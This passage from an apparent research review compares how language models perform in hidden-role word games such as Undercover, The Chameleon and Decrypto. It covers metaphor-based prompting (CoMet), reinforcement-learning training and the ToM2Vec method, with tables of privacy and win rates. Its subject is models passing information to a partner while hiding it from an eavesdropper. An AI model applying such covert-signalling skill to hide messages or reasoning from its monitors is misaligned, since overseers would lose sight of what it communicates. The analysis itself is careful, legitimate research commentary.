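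These are the results for the civilians. The privacy score falls as a player's statements leak more information, and the last column is how often players judged the others' roles correctly:

| Undercover players | Civilians | Civilians win | Privacy | Roles judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 23% | 82% |
| | CoMet without metaphors | 85% | 68% | 85% |
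| | Full CoMet | 85% | 75% | 76% |
| CoMet without metaphors | Step-by-step reasoning | 65% | 17% | 60% |
| | CoMet without metaphors | 55% | 42% | 64% |
| | Full CoMet | 70% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the improvement in privacy came from parts of the system other than the metaphors. Against the simpler opponents, privacy rose from 23% to 68% without metaphors and to 75% with them. The advice to start with vague descriptions may account for much of the improvement. If so, careful instructions can do more than Karabag and colleagues' single number on a scale.

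Whether the partners still understood depended on the opponents. Adding metaphors made civilians worse at judging roles against simpler opponents, and they won no more often. Against stronger opponents, civilians who used metaphors judged roles better and won more often. Xu and Zhong also measured how often a metaphor misled opponents while teammates recognised it, which is close to what a Decrypto speaker needs. With practice, this rate rose by 29% for GPT-4o and 22% for Qwen2.5-72B.

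In a separate comparison, removing the metaphor parts lowered CoMet's win rate from 70% to 45%, a larger effect than either of those in the table, which are 15 points and zero. All of the published win rates for Undercover are multiples of 5%, so Xu and Zhong probably rounded them or played only 20 games per comparison. With 20 games, a difference of 15 points would be about one standard error.

### Training on the games

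Unlike prompts and steering, training changes the model itself, and it could in principle teach a speaker what listeners infer. Several groups trained models on similar games in 2026, but none of their results isolates a speaker's ability to inform a partner without informing an eavesdropper.

He and colleagues, whose trained chameleon was described earlier, taught Qwen3-4B to play Undercover and two other hidden-role games by rewarding it for winning. Its win rate against Gemma-3-27B on those games rose from 33% to 81%. On three games it hadn't practised, including The Chameleon, its win rate rose from 39% to 54%. Giving the untrained model a strategy guide written by GPT-5 raised its win rate on the unpractised games to only 43%, a gain that could be due to chance.

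The 54% combines three games and both sides, so it could rise without any improvement in hiding a secret. Trained players also became more open with their private information. This helps villagers in Werewolves, who have to find hidden enemies by comparing what they know, but it is dangerous in The Chameleon. The improvement was also fragile, because when the researchers repeated the training, the win rate on the unfamiliar games reached 51% and then fell back to 38%.

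*GIFT* (2026) trains models on a version of Undercover in which three civilians win by voting out one undercover player. A revealing description hurts the civilians only if the undercover player uses it to imitate them, so training against an opponent that fails to do this would teach them to describe their word openly. The Codenames training by Deshpande and colleagues has no eavesdropper, so it can't teach secrecy.

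Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2Vec*, trained Qwen3-8B to anticipate another player's reasoning. Before acting, the model produces ten vectors meant to summarise what that player is thinking. During training, it learns to match them to vectors taken from the other player's actual reasoning, and it gets no reward for winning. They then tested the trained model in Decrypto, with untrained copies of Qwen3-8B in the other roles:

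| Model | Wins as partner | Wins as eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.4% | 87.4% |
| Prompted to think about the other player | 12.8% | 88.2% |
| Trained to describe the other player's reasoning in words | 13.6% | 93.0% |
| Trained with ToM2Vec | 14.8% | 93.5% |

With 1,000 games in each role, the improvements over the untrained model are too large to be luck. But the model improved as a listener, and the eavesdropper gained at least as much as the partner did. Sivakumaran and colleagues report no results for the trained model as the speaker. If both sides used the trained model and the speaker's clues stayed as plain as before, the team might be no better off.
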